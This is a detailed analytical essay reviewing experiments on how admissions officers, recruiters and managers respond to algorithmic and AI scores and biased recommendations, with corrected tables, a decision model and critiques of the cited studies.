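The two scores an officer might have seen for an applicant were also often close together. Among applicants whose two scores differed, 45% had scores only one decile apart, and the average gap was about two deciles. Vaccaro and Waldo changed most COMPAS scores by six points between their groups, whereas only about 220 applicants in the admissions experiment had scores six or more deciles apart.

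Another reason for caution is that a yes-or-no outcome can hide a change of opinion, as it did in Fogliato's experiment. An admissions officer could think somewhat better of an applicant with an 8 than of the same applicant with a 5, and reject the applicant either way. Lee and colleagues argue that strong anchoring would have shown up in the admission rates. It probably would have for borderline applicants, but most of these applicants were not borderline.

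### Results by distance between the scores

If officers were following the score, the effect should be larger where the two scores were further apart. Lee and colleagues find no consistent pattern like this and treat the few significant results as probably flukes.

However, for applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, each effect in their breakdown has the wrong sign, given the admission rates printed beside it. At a distance of three deciles, for example, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower, an increase of 3.7 points that the paper prints as a decrease. The error doesn't affect the overall estimate of 0.42. The following table corrects the signs and combines the two groups, weighting them by size.

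| Distance in deciles | Applicants | Effect where Model 1 scored higher | Effect where Model 2 scored higher | Combined effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 (0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 (0.7) |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +2.4 (0.7) |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 (1.1) |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 | −4.3 (1.5) |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 (2.1) |

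With the signs corrected, the results look less like pure noise. There is no effect when the two scores are one decile apart, a positive effect at two deciles and a clearly positive one at three. The effect reverses at five deciles, but that result rests on 12 admitted applicants, 11 of whom were shown with their lower score. Across gaps of two to six deciles, the university admitted about 4.2% of applicants shown with the higher score and 3.1% of those shown with the lower. The difference of 1.1 percentage points has a standard error of about 0.4, so it would be statistically significant on its own.

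This isn't enough to overturn the paper's conclusion. Choosing to start at two deciles after seeing the results makes a significant finding more likely. Another reasonable summary, which assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the distance, gives a weaker result from the same figures: 0.18 points per decile with a standard error of 0.12, which chance could easily explain. Still, the breakdown no longer supports the claim that officers were unmoved even when the models disagreed substantially. It would be worth reanalysing the individual records.

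Lee and colleagues also checked the 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model. About 9% of them were admitted, so an effect should be easier to see in this group. The paper reports an average effect of −0.5 percentage points, but it makes the same sign error here, and its admission rates imply roughly +0.5. The standard error is about 1 point, three times that of the main estimate, so an effect of about a quarter of the admission rate is possible here too.

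### Why admission rates still rise with the score

Under both models, admission rates rose steadily with the displayed decile. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are "consequential inputs", but the pattern would look much the same if officers had never looked at them. For example, an applicant with top grades in hard courses and a national science prize gets a high score because the office has admitted similar people before. The officers then read about the same grades and prize in the file and admit the applicant because of them.

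In the team's accuracy checks, the models ranked applicants from 2020–21 with an AUROC of about 87%, although officers could not have seen these scores that year because the models did not yet exist. A university that saw only that admission rates rose with the score might well conclude that its staff were following the software. The random draw separates the score's influence from its ability to predict what officers would have done anyway.

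The experiment could not measure the effect of showing any score at all, because every application carried one. If officers read every file a little faster because they trusted the software to flag the strong ones, that would affect an applicant with a 3 and an applicant with an 8 alike, and comparing higher and lower scores would not reveal it. To measure this effect, the university would have had to withhold the score from some randomly chosen files.

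### Possible reasons for the weak effect

If the score really had little influence, one reason might be that deciles are coarse. An officer who understands that a decile is only a rank has little reason to care about the difference between a 5 and a 6. Another reason might be that officers had the whole file, including recommendation letters and counsellors' reports that the models didn't use. The participants who judged defendants online had only a short profile, so the score made up a much larger share of what they knew.

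The absence of a cut-off probably mattered as well. An officer who liked an applicant with a 4 did not have to override anything or justify the decision to a supervisor. (Even where a score comes with a default action, as in Kentucky bail hearings, officials often depart from it.)

Training alone is a less convincing explanation, because the Greek teachers were also professionals and still only partly corrected harsh marks. But the teachers were answering a survey, whereas admissions officers read files for a living and work in an office that expects them to use their judgement.

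The officers may also have used the score mainly to decide which files to read first, in which case there is no obvious reason it would have changed their view of a file once they had opened it. Reading order could still affect decisions if officers are tired or have few places left by the time they reach the low-scoring files. Lee and colleagues do not report the order in which officers read the files or how long they spent on each.

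The experiment tested none of these explanations separately, because it varied only the score. It also can't distinguish officers who ignored the score from officers who gave it weight but discounted modest differences. In the second case, a model that badly misjudged an applicant could still do harm, whereas in the first the university gained little from building the tool. The result is therefore a poor guide to an office where a score decides which applications get read at all, or where inexperienced staff have two minutes per file.

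### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech gives its AI score a more formal role. Applicants answer four short questions in up to 120 words each. Two people used to score each answer on a 12-point scale, but since the admissions round that opened in August 2025, one person and one AI model have done so. According to Virginia Tech (2025), a second person reads the answer if the two scores differ by more than two points. Previously, a third person read it only if the two human scores differed by more than four. Admissions staff still make the final decisions.

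The university presents the lower threshold as a way to ensure accuracy, but whether it does so depends on how the AI assigns scores. A model that gave every answer a 7 would be within two points of every human score from 5 to 9, and so would "confirm" them all. Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy when the human and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. The university trained its model on past applicants' essays and the scoring guide, so the model may have learned the human readers' habits, such as overrating fluent prose.

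The AI's influence also depends on when the human reader sees its score, which neither the announcement nor Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) specifies. If readers enter their own score first, the AI can't anchor them, and it mainly determines which answers get another reading. If they see the AI's score first, readers who want to avoid triggering a review have a reason to stay within two points of it. The admissions experiment offers little reassurance about this case, because its officers faced no penalty or extra step for disagreeing with the score.

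The practical case for the system is speed. Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, for about 7,000 places. Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that the university expected to save at least 8,000 hours and send out decisions a month earlier. At four answers per applicant and two minutes per answer, replacing one reader saves about 7,700 hours. Each disagreement takes a second person another two minutes, so if one answer in five needed a second person, the saving would fall to about 6,100 hours.

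There is little published evidence of how well the system works. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, said in an interview reposted in College Admissions News' *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays* that the research team had shown its model to be "as effective as a real person". The university also says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness. But it gave no figures with either claim, so outsiders can't tell how often the AI agrees with human readers, how often a second person has to step in, or whether scores differ between groups of applicants with equally good answers.

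The closest published research is *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads Virginia Tech's research team. The researchers trained language models to find signs in application essays of qualities such as leadership and a wish to help others. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that the models' results largely matched those of human readers. That makes Virginia Tech's claim more plausible, but the study used a different system and scoring guide.

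Past agreement may not last, because applicants now write with AI too. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used software to rate the writing quality of application essays but has stopped. In CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications, admissions offices scramble* (2026), a university spokesperson says the spread of AI writing tools made the ratings less useful. Virginia Tech's questions are about the applicant's fit with the university's mission rather than writing style, which may protect its scores somewhat. But its model learned from earlier years' essays, and a chatbot can produce 120 suitable words about service to others in a few seconds.

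## Recruiters given more and less accurate AI ratings

Nobody knows which applicants in the admissions experiment deserved a place. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) avoided this problem by asking recruiters to judge something a test had already measured. He expected that recruiters might do worse with a more accurate AI, because they would stop reading the files. The algorithms were predictive models that software engineers had written for an earlier study, not the language models that many recruiters use now.

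### 44 applications and four levels of help

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, to assess 44 applications each for a software job. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adults that included a maths test. The recruiters were to judge only maths ability and could invite as many people as they liked. A decision was correct if they invited someone above a set threshold or turned down someone below it, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20. They clicked to open each part of an application, so the software could record how much they looked at and for how long.

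Recruiters were randomly split into four groups. One worked without AI, one had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and one had a "perfect" AI that was always right. Dell'Acqua calls the 75% and 85% versions "bad AI" and "good AI", though the bad one was slightly more accurate than the average recruiter. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. Recruiters first assessed four applications without it and eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right. They then assessed 32 without feedback. The results come from those 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which leaves about 40 in each group.

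| | No AI | Weaker AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | – | about 75% | about 85% | 100% |
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy including confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

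(The figures for the AI groups add the estimated effect of each AI to the average of the group without one.)

### What the weaker AI changed

The main finding is that recruiters with the weaker AI were more accurate than those with the better one. The difference was one percentage point on the decision that matters to an employer, whom to interview, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

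The evidence for the headline finding comes from the other measure of accuracy, which also counts how sure recruiters were of each decision. With extreme confidence, a correct decision scores 10 and a wrong one scores 1. On this scale, recruiters given the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Turning a wrong decision into a right one can add at most nine points, so one extra correct decision in a hundred accounts for at most 0.09 of the 0.21. The rest must come from confidence that better matched the results, which is useful if someone reads the confidence ratings but doesn't change who gets an interview.

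The result for time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group, although they did not click significantly more. Recruiters with the good AI spent only 1.4 seconds less than those with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the two AI groups therefore seems better explained by the weaker AI slowing recruiters down than by the good one making them less attentive. Those with the weaker AI may have spent some of the extra time puzzling over recommendations that looked wrong.

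Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. But their lead over the group without AI didn't grow during the main phase. It was 3.3 percentage points in the first 16 applications and 3.1 in the last 16, so any learning must have happened during practice.

### Experienced recruiters

According to the paper, most of the weaker AI's benefit came from experienced recruiters, because they were more willing to think for themselves. The share of correct decisions in each group was as follows.

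| | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Weaker AI | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Good AI | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Perfect AI | 86.7% | 84.1% |

Experienced recruiters gained more than the others with the weaker AI (3.1 points against 0.4) but less with the perfect AI (10.9 against 16.8). This would make sense if they insisted on their own view even when they had nothing to add. Recruiters with experience of AI tools showed much the same pattern.

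These comparisons are uncertain. Only 49 recruiters were classed as less experienced, roughly a dozen per group, and none of the differences in gains between the two categories is statistically significant. The categories also depend on whether recruiters agreed, after finishing the task, that they had "considerable experience" in the field. Experienced recruiters gained less from the good AI but still made slightly more correct decisions with it than less experienced recruiters did, although Dell'Acqua writes that they performed worse.

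### A model of when to check

Dell’Acqua's explanation for why a better AI could lead to worse decisions is a short mathematical model. A candidate is either good or not, and p is the chance of a good one before anyone has looked. The AI gives a signal s between 0 and 1. How the signal varies depends on the AI's precision, a:

density of s = a × s^(a−1) for a good candidate, and a × (1−s)^(a−1) for a poor one

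At a = 1 every signal is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the AI is useless. As a rises, good candidates' signals cluster near 1 and poor candidates' near 0. A recruiter who sees the signal can work out the chance that the candidate is good:

P = p × s^(a−1) / [p × s^(a−1) + (1−p) × (1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter then either chooses the more likely answer or checks the file. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Checking always reveals the truth but subtracts C from the payoff, so it yields 1 − C for certain. Not checking yields P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore checks only when P lies between C and 1 − C, and otherwise trusts the AI.

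Suppose half of all candidates are good and C is 0.2. The recruiter checks whenever P is between 0.2 and 0.8. When a = 2, P equals s, so the recruiter rejects candidates with signals below 0.2 without checking. A good candidate gets such a signal with probability 0.2², or 4%, and a poor candidate gets one above 0.8 equally often. The final error rate is therefore 4%. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table.

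| Precision a | AI alone is right | Files checked | Final errors | Payoff after checking costs | Final errors if checks are only 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 10.0% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 1.4% | 0.81 | 13.3% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 4.0% | 0.84 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 88% | 26% | 3.7% | 0.91 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.98 | 2.1% |

The recruiter's accuracy follows a U-shape as the AI becomes more precise. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks every file. It falls as the recruiter checks fewer files, then recovers once the AI makes few mistakes. Checking less isn't careless, because each increase in precision saves the recruiter more effort than they lose in accuracy, leaving them better off. The drop in accuracy is a problem for the employer if it cares about errors and not about the recruiter's effort.

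The perfect score at the left end depends on checks always being right. The last column assumes that a check is right only nine times in ten. The recruiter then checks when P is between 0.3 and 0.7. Errors still rise at first, but the best AI now leads to far fewer errors than no AI. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this and describes the accuracy curve in the realistic case as J-shaped.

Even with perfect checks, the model doesn't clearly predict that recruiters in this experiment would make fewer errors with the weaker AI. An AI that is right 75% of the time corresponds to a = 2, and one that is right 85% of the time to a of about 2.7. If C is 0.2, the final error rates are 4.0% with the weaker AI and 4.1% with the better one, a difference too small to detect in an experiment of this size. If checking takes less effort (C = 0.1), the weaker AI leads to fewer errors (1.0% against 1.6%), but if C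 is 0.3, the better AI does (7.1% against 9.0%).

According to a second theorem in the paper, algorithm aversion improves decisions. A recruiter who underestimates the AI will check more files, and in the model a check can only help. But real recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, so their checks were far from infallible. Those with the perfect AI had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases and had seen it succeed in practice, yet they wrongly rejected about 15% of its recommendations, which were all correct.

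### Collins's comparison with the AI alone

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that comparing the recruiters with the AI alone is more important than the experiment's main comparison, between two groups of recruiters. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right 75.4% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right about 75% of the time, so they added nothing. Recruiters with the good AI were right 74.4% of the time, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had simply followed its ratings. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

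The reported numbers support this for the good AI. Of every 100 applications, the AI was right on about 85, and recruiters departed from its recommendation on about 26. Recruiters made 74.4 correct decisions, so they must have corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors and overruled about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Only three in ten of their overrides were right. This is mostly under-reliance, whereas the paper's title and model are about over-reliance. The result also contradicts the model, in which the recruiter never does worse than the AI alone.

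The same calculation gives a strange result for the weaker AI. If recruiters agreed with 53% of its recommendations, then out of every 100 they must have corrected about 24 of its 25 errors and overruled 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. Recruiters spending half a minute on each résumé are unlikely to catch nearly every error. If they had ignored the AI altogether, they would have agreed with it about 61% of the time, assuming their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes. The 53% figure may therefore be wrong, or it may measure something other than plain agreement. The comparison between 75.4% and 75% doesn't depend on it.

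Collins also doubts that the difference between the two AIs would replicate. The instructions differed in several ways. They said the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 85% and 75%, so the wording may have mattered more. He would like to see an experiment that mixes the descriptions. Practice can't have helped recruiters much in telling the AIs apart either, since over eight applications the weaker AI would make two mistakes on average and the good one 1.2.

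Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, overstates the finding. It says recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI "or no AI at all". In the paper, recruiters with the high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those with no AI, on both measures.

The case for removing the recruiter is strong here because the task was narrow. A test had measured the one quality that counted, and the applicants were not trying to impress anybody. Real applicants can use websites that check a résumé against the software employers use, and Dell'Acqua gives this as a reason to keep a person involved. An algorithm that was 85% accurate might become much less accurate once applicants learn what raises their scores. But a recruiter can protect against this only by noticing it, and these recruiters were poor at noticing when the AI was wrong.

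### Managers who overrode a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) uses real hiring data to study overrides. Managers at 15 firms hired people for a routine service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test of skills, personality and judgement. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a colour: green for high potential (48% of applicants), yellow for moderate (32%) or red for low (20%). The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

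The main outcome was how long workers stayed in the job. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so early departures were expensive. Because the firms introduced the test at different times in different places, Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it while accounting for differences between locations and periods. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

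That result shows that the test helped, but not whether managers improved on it. To find out, the team counted *exceptions*, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired green or yellow one. They divided the count by the largest number possible, since a manager with no green applicants can't pass one over. For example, if a manager has three greens and two yellows and hires one of each, the yellow was chosen over two unhired greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is a third. The average rate across 3,700 groups of applicants was 22%.

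Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with a job tenure about 6% shorter. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed at least as long. Adopting the test lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points at an average location, but the gain was 0.14 log points smaller where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher.

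Managers weren't randomly assigned to override the test, so there could be other explanations. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. A workplace that good applicants avoid may also be one that workers soon leave. The pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where managers should run out of green applicants less often.

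They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer in comparisons with reds hired first: passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Applicants who are still available a month later may stay longer because they have few other options, but the team found no relation between the length of the delay and the quality of the worker.

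Workers hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive, based on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. The estimate was slightly negative and close to zero, so the data don't suggest that managers accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers.

This is better evidence against frequent overrides than against every override. A manager who departs from the test twice a year, after a remarkable interview, could be right both times without changing the overall pattern. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion, especially for the managers who use it most, but warn that strict limits could demoralise managers or stop the few with real insight from using it. The HR managers in their study also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

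### The same interviews scored by AI and by recruiters

In those firms, the test's advantage came from a questionnaire. Recruiters should do relatively better with interviews, because they can judge how someone explains a difficult decision. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Monash University in Australia, compared a commercial AI with four professional recruiters on the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The interviewees were applying for jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States.

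The paper describes the supplier only as a major interview platform whose own AI produced the scores. The trial's registration, *The Supply Effects of Additional Screening in Recruitment* (2024), identifies the platform as HireVue. The AI read only transcripts of the answers, and its developers had trained it on experts' ratings of earlier interviews. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and used the same scoring guide without seeing the AI's scores.

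About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. They estimated how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome after a year | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| In work, if unemployed at the time of applying | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

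(The paper's text gives 9.5 for the first figure, but its table gives 7.2.) When the researchers put both scores into one model, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the prediction of a new job.

Noise could explain part of the recruiters' disadvantage, since most applicants had only one human rating. But when all four recruiters rated the same 100 people, their scores correlated at 0.66, which is fairly high, and averaging four ratings would raise the recruiters' 3.9 to only about 4.5. The recruiters' scores for later answers also correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first one, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI, as if the recruiters had made up their minds early. Avery and colleagues call this anchoring, though here the anchor would be the recruiter's own first impression rather than a displayed number. The recruiters' scores also became less predictive as the day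 went on.

The AI predicted who would find a new job better than the recruiters did, but still poorly. Its score explained about 2% of the variation, and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%. Finding a job is also different from doing it well. More than 60% of the largest American companies used HireVue, so applicants who scored well with its AI may have found jobs partly because other employers used the same platform.

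Recorded interviews also deterred applicants, including highly qualified ones. Only 40% of those invited to record answers did so, compared with 68% of those invited to a live video interview and 85% of those who only had to confirm their interest. Ranking the remaining applicants more accurately may not make up for losing half of the original group.

### How much discretion to leave

In Dell'Acqua's study, overriding the good AI did more harm than good. Frequently overriding the job test seems to have done the same, at least judging by job tenure. Awuah and colleagues' study of teacher recruitment in Ghana and the meta-analysis of people working with AI also suggest that overrides do more harm than good.

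Employers have good reason to follow a hiring score when the job is uniform, they have checked the score against the later performance of their own workers, and the person overriding it has little information that the software lacks. The call-centre-like jobs met most of these conditions. The reason is weaker for a senior engineer, because performance is hard to measure and a former colleague's account may outweigh any test. Employers can also ask managers to write down their reason before hiring against the score, then check later which reasons were sound.

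Employers can also have AI gather evidence for people to judge. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a field experiment in which 70,000 applicants had either a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%, although professional recruiters had forecast otherwise. Since starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, the additional hires seem to have been about as likely to stay as the others. The recruiters used AI to obtain raw information, so the result is not evidence against their judgement.

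### AI scores and the gender gap

A displayed score can also change which applicants an assessor favours. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) tested this in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, using real applications for a web developer job. Applicants typed answers to interview questions, and a commercial AI tool, whose supplier the paper does not name, scored each applicant out of 100. According to ArtsHub's *Women believe AI reduces bias in recruitment process*, 500 technology recruiters then rated the applications. Some saw names that revealed the applicants' gender, some saw no names, and some saw both names and AI scores.

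When recruiters saw applicants' names but no AI scores, they rated women substantially lower than men. They rated the two equally when they didn't see names, which suggests that the gap came from knowing the applicant's gender and not from weaker answers. The gap also disappeared when recruiters saw both names and AI scores.

Simple averaging doesn't easily explain why the gender gap disappeared completely. If the AI scored men and women equally and recruiters gave its score half the weight, half the gap should have remained. One possibility is that recruiters had been using gender as a crude guide to ability and stopped once they had a better one. Another is that the AI scored women higher, as the HireVue tool did in the later study, where men made up 48% of the AI's top quarter and 63% of the recruiters'.

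Telling applicants that software rather than a hiring team would assess them also changed who applied. The share of women who completed the application rose from 52% to 69%, while the share of men fell from 60% to 48%. Together, the two effects raised women's representation around the 90th percentile of rated applicants by 160%.

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci calculate that their tool would reduce the number of women near the top, compared with using no AI, only if it were substantially biased against them. Small biases are therefore less worrying in this setting, where the recruiters themselves marked women down. An employer whose recruiters had no such bias would benefit less from the score, and a biased score could do more harm. Experiments with racially biased recommendations have tested this risk directly.

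## Résumé screening with racially biased AI recommendations

In the web developer experiment, AI scores helped because the recruiters had been marking women down. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested the reverse case by showing biased recommendations to people who mostly had no strong preference of their own. Employers and regulators often rely on human reviewers to catch such bias.

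### Five résumés in four minutes

The team recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Data from 528 of them were usable. Each participant screened candidates for four jobs. For each job, they saw a short job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All four were men with similar qualifications. Their names and memberships, such as "Black Student Union", signalled their race. The fifth candidate came from a different racial group and had a résumé written for another job. He served as an attention check. Participants who didn't choose him had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had the majority.

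Participants screened candidates for the first job without AI. For the other three, a green tick or red cross beside each candidate showed what an AI model supposedly recommended. When the recommendations were neutral, one White and one non-White candidate received ticks. When they were severely biased, both candidates from one group received ticks and neither from the other did.

The researchers based the moderate bias on three real language models, which ranked the same résumés under different names. The models clearly preferred White names to Black ones in 44 of 48 comparisons and Black names in three. Some participants saw recommendations that favoured White candidates about as often as these models did, and others saw the same bias reversed. The models are general-purpose, not commercial hiring products. Evidence on such products is only starting to appear. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring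 Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use.

Of the 2,300 completed scenarios, the team dropped 345 in which the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate and another 429 because an error had changed how often the AI recommended candidates, which left 1,526. The first exclusion slightly inflates compliance with the AI. Someone who picks three of the five candidates at random includes the unqualified one 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for someone who takes the two the AI recommended and picks one more at random. The team was therefore more likely to exclude a careless participant's choices if they ignored the AI than if they followed it. This exclusion removed only 15% of scenarios, so it can't explain results as large as the ones below.

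### From 49% to 90%

The table shows the predicted chance that a participant would choose two White candidates and one non-White candidate, alongside the share of AI recommendations that favoured White candidates. High-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
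|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Moderately against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severely against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Severe bias in the AI's recommendations moved choices for high-status jobs by about 40 percentage points in either direction. The effect did not differ significantly between Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates. Participants followed recommendations that contradicted racial stereotypes about as readily as ones that matched them, so they do not seem to have used the AI to justify their own prejudices. There was little sign of the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found among Dutch citizens.

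Participants' choices were less biased than the AI's recommendations only when the AI's bias was severe. The gap was then about 10 points for high-status jobs and 14 or 15 for low-status jobs. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. The trade publication HR Dive reports that Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in her university's press release that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious".

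That reading may be right, but a simpler one fits the same figures. Suppose that people depart from the AI's recommendation in one scenario out of ten, whatever it is. When every recommendation favours White candidates, people then choose White candidates in 90% of scenarios. When 74% of recommendations favour them, departures go both ways and partly cancel out, which gives 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or 69%. The experiment is too small to distinguish 69% from the observed 75%, because each moderate-bias figure is based on only about 70 usable scenarios.

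Participants also had little chance to notice a moderate bias. Each saw only one moderately biased screen, and a tendency to favour one group three times in four cannot be detected from a single case. A recruiter who reviews recommendations one vacancy at a time has the same problem. Detecting the bias requires someone to add up the results across many vacancies.

The percentages in the table differ from each candidate's chance of an interview, because even a participant who copied a severely biased AI had to choose one candidate from the group it rejected. If P is the chance of a mostly White selection, each White candidate gets an interview with probability (1 + P)/2 and each non-White candidate with probability (2 − P)/2. These formulas give the following results for high-status jobs.

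| Recommendations | White candidate's chance | Non-White candidate's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Moderately for White candidates | 88% | 63% |
| Severely for White candidates | 95% | 55% |

White candidates had a 95% chance of being selected when severely biased AI recommendations favored them and a 55% chance when the recommendations were biased against them. This is an algorithmic sensitivity of about 40 points, out of a maximum of 50 in this design. The admissions officers' sensitivity was 0.4 points, but they had full files and received no score indicating whom to admit.

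### What the 90% describes

The 90% figure applies to severe bias, and "people" is a more accurate term for the participants than "recruiters", so "recruiters follow biased AI 90% of the time" oversimplifies these results. HR Dive ties the figure to severe bias, but its summary begins with "human recruiters". The University of Washington's own release uses "people" in its headline, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

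The participants were members of the public, not people recruited as recruiters. About 37% had no experience of hiring or managing staff, and the rest may have managed a shop or hired one assistant. Professional recruiters might do better, but the experiment gives no particular reason to expect it, since hiring experience did not help to predict participants' choices. (Dell'Acqua's freelance recruiters often overrode the AI, though usually wrongly.)

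The 90% figure also comes from the condition with the most extreme bias, where the AI recommended every White candidate and no others. A simple count would easily reveal that bias in an employer's software. The 75% figure is more relevant to software with the kind of bias the researchers measured in real models. It means participants passed on roughly all of that bias, within a margin of about ten points.

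### A tie-breaker between equal candidates

The researchers wanted candidates who differed in race but not in quality. They used ChatGPT to write eight work histories for each job, had 40 people rate how qualified the candidates seemed, and kept the four histories with the most similar ratings. The matching was rough because each history got about five ratings, but most of the remaining differences were small.

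This makes the experiment a clean test of whether bias passes from the AI to the person, but a poor test of how strongly people rely on the AI. Suppose a participant values a tick as much as two extra points of quality on a 100-point scale. The tick would then decide only choices between candidates less than two points apart. If all four candidates are equally good, this participant follows the AI every time despite giving it hardly any weight, and so makes the same choices as someone who trusts it completely.

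It was also reasonable for participants to follow the tick. They had four minutes to leave out one of four suitable people, the files gave them no clear reason to choose one over another, and they were told only that an AI had predicted who should get an interview. Following the prediction didn't lower the quality of the people selected, so we can't conclude that participants would have picked a weaker White candidate over a stronger Black one.

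A biased tie-breaker is still serious for the applicants. In a pool like the insurance company's 400, dozens of people may be about equally suitable for the last ten interview places. If the software consistently recommends those with White names, it can exclude many good applicants even though everyone it recommends is suitable, so no manager will notice a drop in quality.

Researchers would have to vary the gap in quality between candidates, and see when people overrule the AI, to find out how far its influence reaches. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that did part of this, without racial bias. It gave 694 professionals who screen job applications one suitable and one unsuitable résumé. Some also received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human expert, which was either consistent or inconsistent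 with the résumés. When the algorithm's recommendation was inconsistent, the professionals favoured the unsuitable candidate. So recommendations can affect choices even when the candidates are not equally suitable, at least with two fictitious résumés and a decision that has no consequences.

### Following advice they rated poorly

The professionals in that study said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but the algorithm still misled them. Wilson's participants showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Even the 8% who called the AI's recommendations poor after the task were about 45 percentage points less likely to select mostly White candidates for a high-status job when the AI was severely biased against White candidates than when they had no AI.

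The 8% is about 42 people, of whom roughly ten would have seen that combination of job and bias, so the 45-point figure could easily be far off. The result for people who called the recommendations unimportant is a little more reliable because they made up 15% of the sample. On average, severe bias moved their choices by only 4 points when it matched racial stereotypes but by 49 points when it contradicted them.

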